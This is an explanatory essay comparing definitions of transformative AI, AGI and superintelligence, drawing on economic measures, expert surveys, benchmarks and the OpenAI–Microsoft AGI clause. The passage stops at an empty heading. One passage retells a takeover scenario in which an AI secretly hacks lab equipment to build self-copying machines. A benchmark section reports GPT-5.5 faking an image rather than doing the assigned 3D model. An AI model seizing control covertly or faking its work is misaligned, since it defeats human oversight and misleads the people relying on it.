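Some of AI's benefits might never appear in measured output. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue in a 2025 paper that GDP misses free digital services and quality improvements in personalised ones. If AI gave everyone an excellent free tutor and doctor, people could be much better off while measured output fell, because they would stop paying for the human versions. Better statistics could capture some of these benefits.

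Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, has a more serious objection. His 2020 essay *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* argues that the most important moment for anyone worried about AI is the point after which people can no longer do much to prevent a catastrophe. That point could come before output has risen noticeably. A developer might keep its best system in-house to speed up its own research, or a government might use one to break into its rivals' computers, and either could shift power decisively without selling much.

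A reader's comment under *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* takes this to its extreme with two stories about an AI that tries to take over the world using self-copying microscopic machines. In the first, it secretly hacks laboratory equipment to make them. In the second, it earns about half of GDP and then pays people to build them. Everyone dies in both stories, but only the second includes an economic boom. Whether growth comes first depends on which plan is quicker and safer for the AI.

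The main reply is that slightly weaker systems would probably come before a machine this powerful, and companies would use them to make money. For this reason, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that world output would probably double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so on this view economists would see the change coming. The reply depends on gradual progress and quick adoption. If companies need years to reorganise around each new model, as they did with electric motors, the next few models could arrive before the first has any visible effect on output.

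Governments might also slow adoption on purpose. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a 2024 paper by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, which finds that a society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and its users don't bear all of them. A society that did this could have very capable AI and ordinary economic growth for a long time.

Kokotajlo's objection is strongest against using growth as a warning sign. A government that waited for 20 percent growth before regulating AI might act too late, and would do better to watch what AI systems can do and who controls them. The objection is weaker against using growth to measure the size of a transition, since a world economy that doubled every three years would have changed enormously whatever else had happened. But an AI takeover that destroyed the economy would be at least as large a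 transition as the Industrial Revolution, so it would meet Karnofsky's original definition without producing the growth that Cotra's requires.

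## Narrow, broad and radical levels of transformation

Karnofsky's and Cotra's definitions each set a single threshold, which is too high for a change as large as electrification to meet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, instead proposed a scale with a named level for changes of that size.

### One term for two sizes of change

Some researchers at the time used "transformative AI" for a change like the one electricity brought, and others reserved it for something like the Industrial Revolution. Consultants used similar language for AI's existing effects on businesses. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four published definitions and found that none was precise enough for forecasting. One of them, by Dafoe, described AI that could bring "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which leaves open what counts as radical. Another,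 from Gruetzemacher's earlier work, measured the change in economically useful work, but he and Whittlestone thought this gave only a lower bound.

Their 2019 solution had two levels. *Transformative AI* leads to social change comparable to that from a single general-purpose technology, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine or nuclear power. *Radically transformative AI* leads to change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

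Their "transformative AI" is therefore a lower level than Karnofsky's. What he calls transformative AI, they call radically transformative AI.

They based the distinction between the levels partly on Muehlhauser's chart of human well-being. Electricity and the internet changed daily life, but neither seems to have changed the long-run measures as industrialisation did. They also drew on Robert Ayres, who divided the period since 1770 into five "technological transformations", such as the switch from water power to coal and the merging of computers with telecommunications. Ayres's scheme makes the distinction less clear, because his first two transformations together make up the first Industrial Revolution. A radical change may then be several ordinary ones added together, and the level we assign to it will depend on the length of the period we consider.

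### The three levels of the published version

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, the version Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone later published, adds a bottom level for changes confined to one part of society.

| Level | How much of life changes | Measures of human progress | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain, such as warfare | No radical change needed | Nuclear weapons |
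| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society | No radical change needed | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society | Radical change | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

At every level, the change must be practically irreversible. The middle level differs from the narrow one in breadth, and the radical level differs from the middle one in *extremity*, meaning a very large change in a short time. Such a change appears as a break in measures such as life expectancy and income.

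The 2019 version had a third dimension, *fundamentality*, for how much a change alters the basic ways people live, work and organise themselves. It helps exclude cases like the felt-tipped pen, which people use everywhere without living any differently. The published version lacks this dimension and relies on the phrase "most important aspects of life" to exclude them.

A low level on this scale means that a change is confined to one domain, but the change can still be as worrying as a broader one because the scale doesn't measure harm. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe the effect of nuclear weapons on conflict between great powers as sudden, fundamental and irreversible, yet much less general than the effect of steam or electricity. Nuclear weapons are therefore only narrowly transformative, although a nuclear war could do more harm than electricity has done good. The same could be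 true of some uses of AI. If drone swarms changed warfare and little else, they would count as narrowly transformative however many people they killed.

### Agreeing on the facts but not on the verdict

Suppose it is 2050 and AI has spread about as widely as electricity did. Most workplaces, schools and clinics depend on AI. Productivity growth has been 1.5 percentage points higher for twenty years, so output per hour is about 35 percent higher than it would have been, and people live two years longer.

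An economist using the three-level scale says that transformative AI has arrived, because the change is broad and hard to undo. A grant-maker using Karnofsky's definition says it hasn't, because a gain of 35 percent in income per person and two years in life expectancy is nowhere near comparable to the change between 1800 and 2000, when income per person rose many times over and life expectancy rose by about 36 years. They agree on every statistic, but if both had predicted "transformative AI by 2050", the economist would now claim to have been right and the grant-maker would admit to having been wrong.

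### What counts as practically irreversible?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat irreversibility as the core feature of transformative technology. They connect it with *lock-in*, which happens when a technology is so widely used for some purpose that changing course is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Their mildest example is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878. Many people think its layout is poor, but too much now depends on it for anyone to replace it.

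The car easily passes the test of irreversibility. In a suburb designed for driving, homes are too far from shops and jobs for people to walk, so getting rid of cars would mean rebuilding the suburb. This is consistent with the scale, which gives the internal combustion engine as an example of the middle level. But irreversibility is a modest requirement, since even the keyboard meets it. The keyboard is left off the scale because typing layouts aren't an important enough part of life.

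Nuclear power, which the 2019 version lists beside electricity and the combustion engine, is a harder case because Germany shut its last nuclear power stations in 2023 and used other sources of electricity. Nuclear weapons are different, because a state that scraps its warheads still lives in a world where people know how to build them. One country's ability to give up a technology therefore doesn't show whether the whole world could.

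Changes in staffing and training would be better evidence that a shift to AI is irreversible than the number of users. A company can cancel a subscription in an afternoon, but if it had dismissed the people who used to do the work, and colleges had stopped training their successors, going back might take a decade. Researchers could look for such changes without waiting a century to see whether anyone reversed them. They would still have to decide how much cost and delay makes a reversal "practically" impossible, because the definition gives no figure.

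Whether a change is practically irreversible also depends on the tools people have. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that radically transformative AI could undo things that once looked permanent, such as the inequality between nations that colonialism left, or entrench them further. A change that is practically irreversible in 2030 could therefore be easy to reverse by 2060.

### Would the middle level come first?

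Governments would get a warning if radical change always followed a period of ordinary transformation. History gives some support for that sequence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that a single general-purpose technology at least started each of the two great revolutions, with plant domestication starting the agricultural revolution and steam power the industrial one. They call the alternative a "radical shift", in which, for example, researchers in a secret programme have one decisive idea and deploy it before AI has had any comparable effect on society. In 2019 they thought this very unlikely.

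The published version is more cautious and calls the question underexplored. It notes that a lower level need not lead to a higher one, since nuclear weapons changed warfare without leading, at least directly, to anything broader. It also says that a sudden technical advance could skip the lower levels.

Two revolutions are very few cases to generalise from, and historians dispute one of them. Lipsey and his co-authors judged that steam played a relatively minor role in the Industrial Revolution before 1830. The published version also suggests that radical changes in the past seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with social conditions, which is a better argument for an intermediate stage. AI may itself be such a cluster, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robotics. These parts are unlikely to mature all at once, so some large effects should appear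 before the rest.

Even so, the warning might not be visible in time. Radically transformative systems could appear while hospitals and manufacturers were still reorganising around the first wave of AI, before statistics showed a change as large as the one electricity brought.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think the middle level deserves attention whether or not radical transformation follows. They found it plausible that AI would reach the middle level within about a decade, possibly through larger language models. Earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly enough for entrepreneurs to find new work for displaced workers, but there might not be time for this if AI changes society so quickly. AI at this level could also cause a catastrophe by making biological or nuclear risks worse, and research on controlling a future superintelligence would not be enough to prevent that.

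### Silver's Technological Richter Scale

The American statistician Nate Silver proposed a finer scale in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. His Technological Richter Scale borrows two features from the scale for earthquakes. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, and events become rarer as they become larger. The bottom of the scale is an idea that somebody has in the shower and never finishes. The upper levels run as follows:

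- **Level 6** is a candidate for technology of the year. Post-it notes are at the low end and the video recorder is near the top.
- **Level 7** is one of the leading inventions of a decade, such as credit cards or social media.
- **Level 8** is a candidate for technology of the century, such as electricity, cars or the internet.
- **Level 9** is one of the most important inventions of all time, such as fire, the wheel, agriculture or the printing press.
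- **Level 10** starts a new epoch for the whole planet. AI taking humanity's dominant position would qualify.

Silver's level 8 corresponds roughly to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, and his level 9 to their radical one. The two scales differ sharply on nuclear weapons, which Silver puts at level 9. He admits that many people hardly notice them in daily life, but he counts the chance that they will destroy humanity. A scale with one number has to weigh breadth against danger, and Silver gives priority to danger, whereas the two researchers give priority to breadth.

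Placing a technology on the scale is largely a matter of opinion. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the blogger Zvi liked the scale but objected to Silver putting the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at level 7 and the microwave oven at level 6. Readers he polled voted heavily against the blockchain, even when it was compared with level 6 inventions.

Zvi also disagreed with Silver about AI. Writing when GPT-4 was still the standard, he argued that existing models already guaranteed about level 8, once they became cheaper and people learned to use them. He was rating AI's eventual effects, and conceded that the models' impact so far was smaller than that of level 7 technologies. Only 45 percent of his readers agreed that even the next generation of models would eventually matter as much as the internet.

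He found it hard to imagine AI stopping at level 9, because a system that powerful could probably help to build something smarter than people, which would be level 10. If he is right, level 10 would follow soon after level 9, and reaching level 9 would give little warning. The argument depends on AI being able to improve AI, whereas agriculture and the printing press could not improve themselves.

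### What experts expect by 2040

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) used Silver's scale to survey a panel of 339 AI experts, of whom about 40 percent worked in computer science, 35 percent in policy, 15 percent in industry and 10 percent in economics. The researchers asked how likely AI was to reach each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040, judged by its "net impact on human society" compared with past technologies. They added the Industrial Revolution to the examples for level 9, which brings that level closer to Karnofsky's threshold.

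In the first round, in summer 2025, the median expert expected a "technology of the century", according to the summary that Wladawsky-Berger quotes. Murphy and colleagues report that experts put the chance of level 9 or above at 32 percent, while the general public put it at 22 percent.

The panel answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average probabilities for experts and for "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events:

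| Level reached by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, such as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts' probability of "transformative AI" by 2040 depends heavily on which definition is used. Adding up their column gives a 70 percent chance of level 8 or higher, which is roughly what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mean by the term. The chance of level 9 or higher, which is closer to what Karnofsky means, is 35 percent.

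Expected levels rose slightly over those nine months. Among experts who took part both times, the mean went from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters it went from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the share of experts who thought level 8 most likely grew from 38 to 53 percent, while the superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

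A mean level of about 8 sounds as if experts expect another electricity, but averaging levels hides the extremes. Take Silver's tenfold steps literally and count a level 8 technology as one unit of impact. The experts' average probabilities then imply an expected impact of

$$0.35 \times 1 + 0.24 \times 10 + 0.11 \times 100 = 13.75$$

units, with almost nothing to add from the lower levels. This is nearly fourteen times the impact of electricity, and four fifths of it comes from the 11 percent chance of level 10. Nobody has a real unit for impact, so the total means little in itself. It does show that someone preparing for the future would care much more about the small probability at the top than about the average.

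The survey has two weaknesses as a forecast. First, participants faced no penalty for careless probabilities. Murphy and colleagues told them that this question would never be scored against an outcome, because it is "inherently subjective", and instead offered prizes for well-argued explanations. Second, the word "net" is ambiguous. Someone who expected AI to cure many diseases and cause terrible wars might choose a low level because the two roughly cancel out, or level 9 because so much had changed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale avoids this problem because it measures how much society changes without subtracting the harm from the good.

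## Artificial general intelligence defined by economic work

The experts who used Silver's scale had to judge AI's net effect on humanity, which nobody can measure. Paid work is better recorded, through data such as wages and hours, and several definitions of AGI are based on it. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the wording "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a definition by form.

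### Outperforming workers or transforming the economy

Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI lists the Charter definition beside a looser one, which covers any AI that causes as profound a change as cheaply replacing all human labour would. The looser wording comes from a 2022 competition that Nick Beckstead announced for the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed its forecasts about AI, one of which was a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2043. FTX soon filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead warned entrants that they would probably not receive the money.

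Beckstead asked readers to imagine a world in which a computer program could do any person's job for $25 an hour or less, so that some companies had only AI managers and AI workers. AI would count as AGI if it powered a transformation as large as the one in that world, "in economic terms or otherwise". It wouldn't have to replace every worker, and he thought Karnofsky's PASTA would probably qualify. Human extinction would automatically count as a large enough transformation, even if it produced no economic growth.

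The Charter definition is based on capability, while Beckstead's is based on effect. A company could meet the Charter definition with a system it never released, but Beckstead's requires the transformation to happen. Conversely, AI that only did scientific research might transform the economy while people remained better at most jobs, which would meet Beckstead's definition but not the Charter's.

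Beckstead's threshold is also odd because it depends on the effect of a hypothetical event, full substitution. Economists disagree about how much this would speed up growth, and he let entrants make their own assumptions. As a result, someone who expects AI to have a smaller economic effect could announce AGI earlier. A person who expects bottlenecks to hold growth to 6 percent a year could do so at 6 percent, while someone who expects 30 percent would wait for a change of about that size.

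### What counts as "most economically valuable work"?

The word "most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages. Karnofsky's condition for transformative AI shows how jobs and wages can give different answers, and counting tasks can also change the result. Suppose every job consists of ten equally long tasks, and an AI does eight of them better than people in every job. It outperforms people at 80 percent of tasks but can't take over a single job. Another AI might do every task in 40 percent of jobs and none in the rest. It wouldn't outperform people at most tasks or most jobs, but it could put far more people out of work.

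A total based on wages also leaves out unpaid work of great economic value, such as parents' care for their own children.

Read literally, the Charter definition includes physical work such as building, nursing and cooking, so software alone would meet it only if computer-based work made up more than half of all economically valuable work. Another definition in Maas's list refers to "the full range of human cognitive ability across all economically valuable tasks". This is stricter about how many tasks AI must do, but it seems to leave out manual skill.

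"Outperform" is ambiguous too. A system that drafted better contracts than any lawyer but cost $10,000 an hour would outperform lawyers without replacing any of them. Some definitions address this by setting a cost limit. For a 2023 essay contest, Open Philanthropy described AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Beckstead's $25 an hour is easier to check, but a system at that price would not save money for an employer whose staff earn $15 an hour.

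The Charter also does not specify whether the machines must outperform typical workers or leading professionals, or whether those people may use AI tools. If they may, the standard rises with every new model, because the machine has to outperform a person using the same machine.

### The shifting-basket problem

Even if everyone agreed on these points, the result would depend on which year's work they counted, because people move into other jobs when machines take over the old ones.

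Suppose that 75 of every 100 workers in a country farmed in 1800, and that today two people with machines produce the same food, while the other 73 work as nurses, drivers and programmers. Machines have taken over almost three quarters of the work people did in 1800, but that is a very small share when measured by today's jobs, because only 2 percent of them are in farming. Tractors aren't highly autonomous, but the two shares would differ just as much if tractors drove themselves.

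Counting by value makes the problem worse, because work becomes cheaper when machines do it. For example, an economy pays 100 units for all its work, and an AI learns to do the part worth 60. Competition then cuts the price of that part from 60 units to 6. The people who used to do it find new jobs that pay 60 units in total, and the remaining work still pays 40. The AI's work is now worth 6 units out of 106, or less than 6 percent. The AI met the definition at first but no longer does, even though its abilities haven't changed.

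One reply is that AI might also be able to do the new jobs people move into. In *Remote Labor Index*, a study of how much freelance work AI can do, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) contrast AI with the electronic calculator, which took over the work of people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they retrained for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have general mental skills much like ours, and could therefore do new jobs as they appeared.

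This is plausible for an AI that can do *all* current work, but the Charter requires only *most* of it. People would probably move to work the AI still did badly, and its success elsewhere would be weak evidence that it could learn that work too. The outcome would then depend on how quickly people retrain compared with how quickly AI learns the same jobs. If people need two years and AI needs six months, changing occupation would protect them only briefly.

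Karnofsky counted only the work done in 2016, so the set of work being measured stays fixed. An AI that has met his jobs condition can't later fail it just because work has become cheaper or people have changed jobs.

A test based on the jobs of 2016 slowly loses its connection with social change. If AI first meets the condition in 2070, when only a tenth of people still do anything like those jobs, most workers may hardly notice. Job titles also outlast the work they describe, so a judge in 2070 would need good records of what an accountant did in 2016 and how well they did it. A more recent base year would keep the test relevant, and statisticians who measure inflation update their basket of goods for a similar reason. But each update would bring back some of the original problem, since it would drop work that machines had made cheap and add work that people had moved into.

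### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

These ambiguities became commercially important when OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a condition in a contract. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

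The Charter's wording was too vague to settle when OpenAI had achieved AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an unpublished agreement from the previous year set a more concrete test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less depended on the result than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. However, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel verified AGI or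 until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

The panel's role lasted six months. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft run until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but OpenAI may now license its technology to others. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. The companies replaced the clause with dates and a cap on payments, which can be checked without defining AGI. In the same month OpenAI published a new set of principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less focused on AGI than the 2018 Charter.

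### What a profit test measures

The $100 billion figure made sense as a contract term. The earliest investors had agreed to a maximum return, and under this test Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay that return in full. But the figure is a poor definition of AGI, because profit depends on many things besides what a machine can do.

A company could earn $100 billion over many years from a popular product with limited abilities. Several technology companies have each earned more than that, and their products are not generally called AGI. But a machine that could do every job might earn very little. If three companies had equally good machines, each would have to cut its prices to keep its customers, who would then get most of the benefit. A company can also postpone its profits by spending its revenue on data centres.

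The reported wording required only the "ability" to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have met the test before earning them. That would have made the test harder to check, because the companies would have had to agree on a forecast of sales, prices and costs.

### Testing AI on paid work

Researchers have started to test AI directly on work that people do for a living. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. The researchers chose occupations with large total wages in which at least 60 percent of tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task took an expert about seven hours on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's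 without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, did as well or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The projects include animations, floor plans and product designs, and took freelancers 29 hours on average. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5 percent of projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991.

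In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compare these two tests with APEX-Agents, whose tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law include folders of irrelevant files. A newer test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, covers longer professional workflows in 55 sub-industries. The table combines their figures with the Remote Labor Index results from Scale Labs.

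| Test | How the AI's work is judged | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts compare it with a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | An AI grader checks it against a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | People decide whether a client would accept it | 21.25% (autumn 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Graders check for a verifiable outcome | 45.9% (autumn 2026) |

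In February 2026 the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4 percent. AI matched or beat professionals on most of the paid work sampled in GDPval but on almost none of the work in the Remote Labor Index, so a claim that it had met the Charter definition would have depended on the sample used. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual work. Project length seems to matter less than the type of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that AI was no less successful on projects that had taken people longer.

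Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly, but better testing probably accounts for part of the increase. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little suitable software. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours and providing more than 30 professional applications, plus a second AI to criticise the first one's work. It still used human judges, because an automated judge had passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects while people accepted only 6.25 percent. In one case GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D.

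### From passing a test to replacing a worker

Mazeika and colleagues also measure how much AI would reduce the cost of the whole set of projects, a figure they call "autoflation". They take the AI's cost for each project it completes more cheaply than a person, and the freelancer's price for the rest:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost using the cheapest successful method for each project}}{\text{cost using only freelancers}}$$

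Suppose one project costs $200 and another $800, and AI completes the first for $50 but fails at the second. Autoflation is $1 - 850/1000$, or 15 percent. The formula leaves out what the client spent on the failed attempt. If that also cost $50, the true saving is 10 percent. The omitted cost can be large when most projects fail. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, and it succeeded on 15.8 percent of them. If every attempt had used the full budget, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average freelance price of $633. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but a client would also have to pay somebody to find the failures.

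Checking takes time even when AI usually succeeds. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an arrangement in which an expert tries the AI first and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. If the task takes the expert $H$ hours, checking takes $R$ hours and the AI succeeds with probability $w$, the expert's average time with a single attempt is

$$R + (1-w)H$$

For a seven-hour task with one hour of checking and a success rate of 74 percent, the expected time is $1 + 0.26 \times 7$, or about 2.8 hours. The expert saves about 60 percent of the time but still has to check every task.

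The real saving may be smaller, because both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the AI all the information it needs at the start. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they supplied less. In an ordinary job, people must work out what a client wants, ask colleagues and change course halfway through. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, so even a score of 100 percent wouldn't show that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI that scores highly to change how people work more than whether they work. Workers would spend less time producing things themselves and more time delegating tasks to AI and checking the results, as programmers already do.

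Tests like these also become outdated. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of GDPval tasks assume a date that has already passed. One task requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

Even if the time saving were reliable, the number of people who lose their jobs would also depend on demand. Experts who need 2.8 hours instead of seven can do about two and a half times as much work. A firm can then manage with 40 percent of its experts if customers want no more work than before, but it needs all of them if lower prices lead customers to order two and a half times as much. Employment data are needed to tell which is happening.

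## Machine superintelligence defined by its effects

"Superintelligence" means a mind that far surpasses ours in nearly every kind of thinking, paid or unpaid. A machine that could do every paid job might not qualify, because it might be no more intelligent than the people it replaced. Most definitions require only this superior ability, but one also requires that the machine could transform technology and the economy quickly.

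### Definitions by ability

The British statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), describing a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition covers only the machine's abilities, but Good also predicted its effects. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it showed us how to keep it under control. He also claimed, at the start of the paper, that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

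The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence several times in similar terms. In *FAQ* (1998), a post to an internet mailing list, he described an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He left open whether it would be conscious, and whether it would run on a computer or on a human brain with extra circuitry. Wikipedia and many others quote his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters to us. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing.

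In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) argued that human brain power is probably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. He expected a superintelligence, which would "by definition" be much better at inventing than we are, to be able to develop new medicines, weapons and spacecraft quickly. If he is right about the limit, a definition doesn't need to mention effects, because any superintelligence could produce them. But if progress also depends on slow experiments and scarce equipment, the effects are a separate requirement, which a highly intelligent machine might not meet.

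### The version with an effects clause

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, define machine superintelligence as general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities and is "capable of bringing about revolutionary technological and economic advances". These advances must span a very wide range of sectors and happen much faster than is typical of present-day civilisation.

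A machine therefore has to meet one condition on its abilities and another on what it could do to the world. The condition on effects has three measures:

- *Depth.* The advances must be revolutionary. Software that made every office slightly more efficient would fail this test.
- *Breadth.* They must reach many sectors. A machine that cured every disease but changed nothing outside medicine would fail.
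- *Speed.* They must come much faster than usual. Electricity changed most of the economy, but over decades.

None of these measures has a numerical threshold, but Bostrom and colleagues describe a scenario in which economic growth rates rise "plausibly by several orders of magnitude". Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires one order of magnitude, or a tenfold increase. Two would turn 3 percent growth into 300 percent, and the economy would double every six months. Three would give 3,000 percent growth and a doubling about every ten weeks. The scenario is a prediction, however, and a machine could meet the definition of machine superintelligence with a smaller effect.

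A machine could also meet one condition without the other. A superintelligence that cost too much to run might not meet the condition on effects, or Karnofsky's Definition 2. A billion cheap copies of a machine no more intelligent than a good scientist might transform the economy through their numbers. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that cheap human-level machines would probably be enough to raise world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years. If so, the required effects could occur before any machine became superintelligent.

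The word "capable" does not specify what resources the machine would have. A surgeon is still capable of operating when the hospital is closed, so it seems fair to assume that the machine would have ordinary access to laboratories and factories. Physical limits are harder to ignore. If testing a drug takes years no matter who designed it, even the most intelligent machine might not be capable of a very fast revolution in medicine. The definition would then exclude a machine that easily met Bostrom's 2014 definition.

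### Which policy aims depend on the effects?

Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence is coming, without arguing that it is likely, and ask how policy should change. To avoid choosing between ideologies, they look for changes that people with different values could all accept. For example, they ask whether superintelligence would give someone reason to care more about economic equality, however much that person cares about it today.

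They identify 13 special features of the transition and derive policy aims from them. They don't sort the features by which half of the definition each depends on, but readers can do so from the descriptions.

| Feature of the transition | Policy aim | Does it depend on the effects condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Technological opportunity | Reach safe superintelligence and its benefits soon | Yes |
| Risk of destruction by AI | Develop safety techniques and make sure developers use them | No |
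| Failures of global coordination | Be able to stabilise the world in time to avert catastrophe | Partly |
| Turbulence | Keep political systems stable and adaptable | Yes |
| Risks imposed on everyone | Give everyone a share of the benefits | Partly |
| Reshuffling of wealth and power | Avoid needless concentration and upheaval | Partly |
| Uncertainty about who will gain | Arrange safety nets in advance | Partly |
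| Vast new wealth | Fund many widely acceptable causes at tiny relative cost | Yes |
| Interests of digital minds | Prevent their mistreatment | No |
| Rapid copying of digital minds | Coordinate the creation of new beings | No |
| Unfamiliar, technical problems | Govern with wisdom and technical understanding | Partly |
| Pace of events | Decide quickly, or slow development down | Yes |
| Undermining of existing norms | Adapt laws and principles | No |

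The argument about vast new wealth depends on the effects condition. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large world output would have to be for 5 percent of it to pay everyone $40,000 a year. With 7.6 billion people, it would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. That is about six doublings, which would take about 210 years at the past century's pace of one doubling of output per person every 35 years or so, but only six years if output doubled every year. They argue that in such a rich world, it would matter more that the powerful always gave something than how much they gave.

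Digital minds could raise moral concerns without any economic revolution. Developers already create large numbers of artificial agents during training and discard most of them. Bostrom and colleagues say that it is unclear how sophisticated such agents can become before their suffering matters morally, and that the problem may arise well before AI reaches human level. Copying could also disrupt elections if digital minds could vote, because one voter could become a million overnight. A "super-persuader", a machine that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, would also threaten existing norms, because a person's consent would no longer show that a deal was fair.

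The "partly" cases have more than one cause. Bostrom and colleagues worry that new technologies might make it cheap to destroy humanity, which would require fast invention. They also worry that developers will neglect safety in a race to be first, which requires only that developers *expect* a large prize.

A politician who doubts that AI could transform the economy quickly therefore still has reasons to fund safety research and consider the treatment of digital minds, but much less reason to support emergency powers. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that governments may need to change constitutions and impose global rules faster than countries normally negotiate treaties. Such changes would be risky to make for a revolution that might not come. As an alternative, they suggest slowing AI development so that ordinary decision-making can keep up.

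### From ability to effect

Bostrom and colleagues describe a scenario in which cheap machines replace almost all human labour, including research. Early superintelligent machines build better ones, which speed up invention in fields such as medicine and energy, and economic growth rises sharply. Bostrom and colleagues assume these steps, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, try to justify the most important one, from automated research to faster invention. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

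To show what this would mean, they imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

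Such a speed-up would be dangerous because human thought and institutions would not speed up with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to living through the last century with everybody awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

### The arithmetic of a century in a decade

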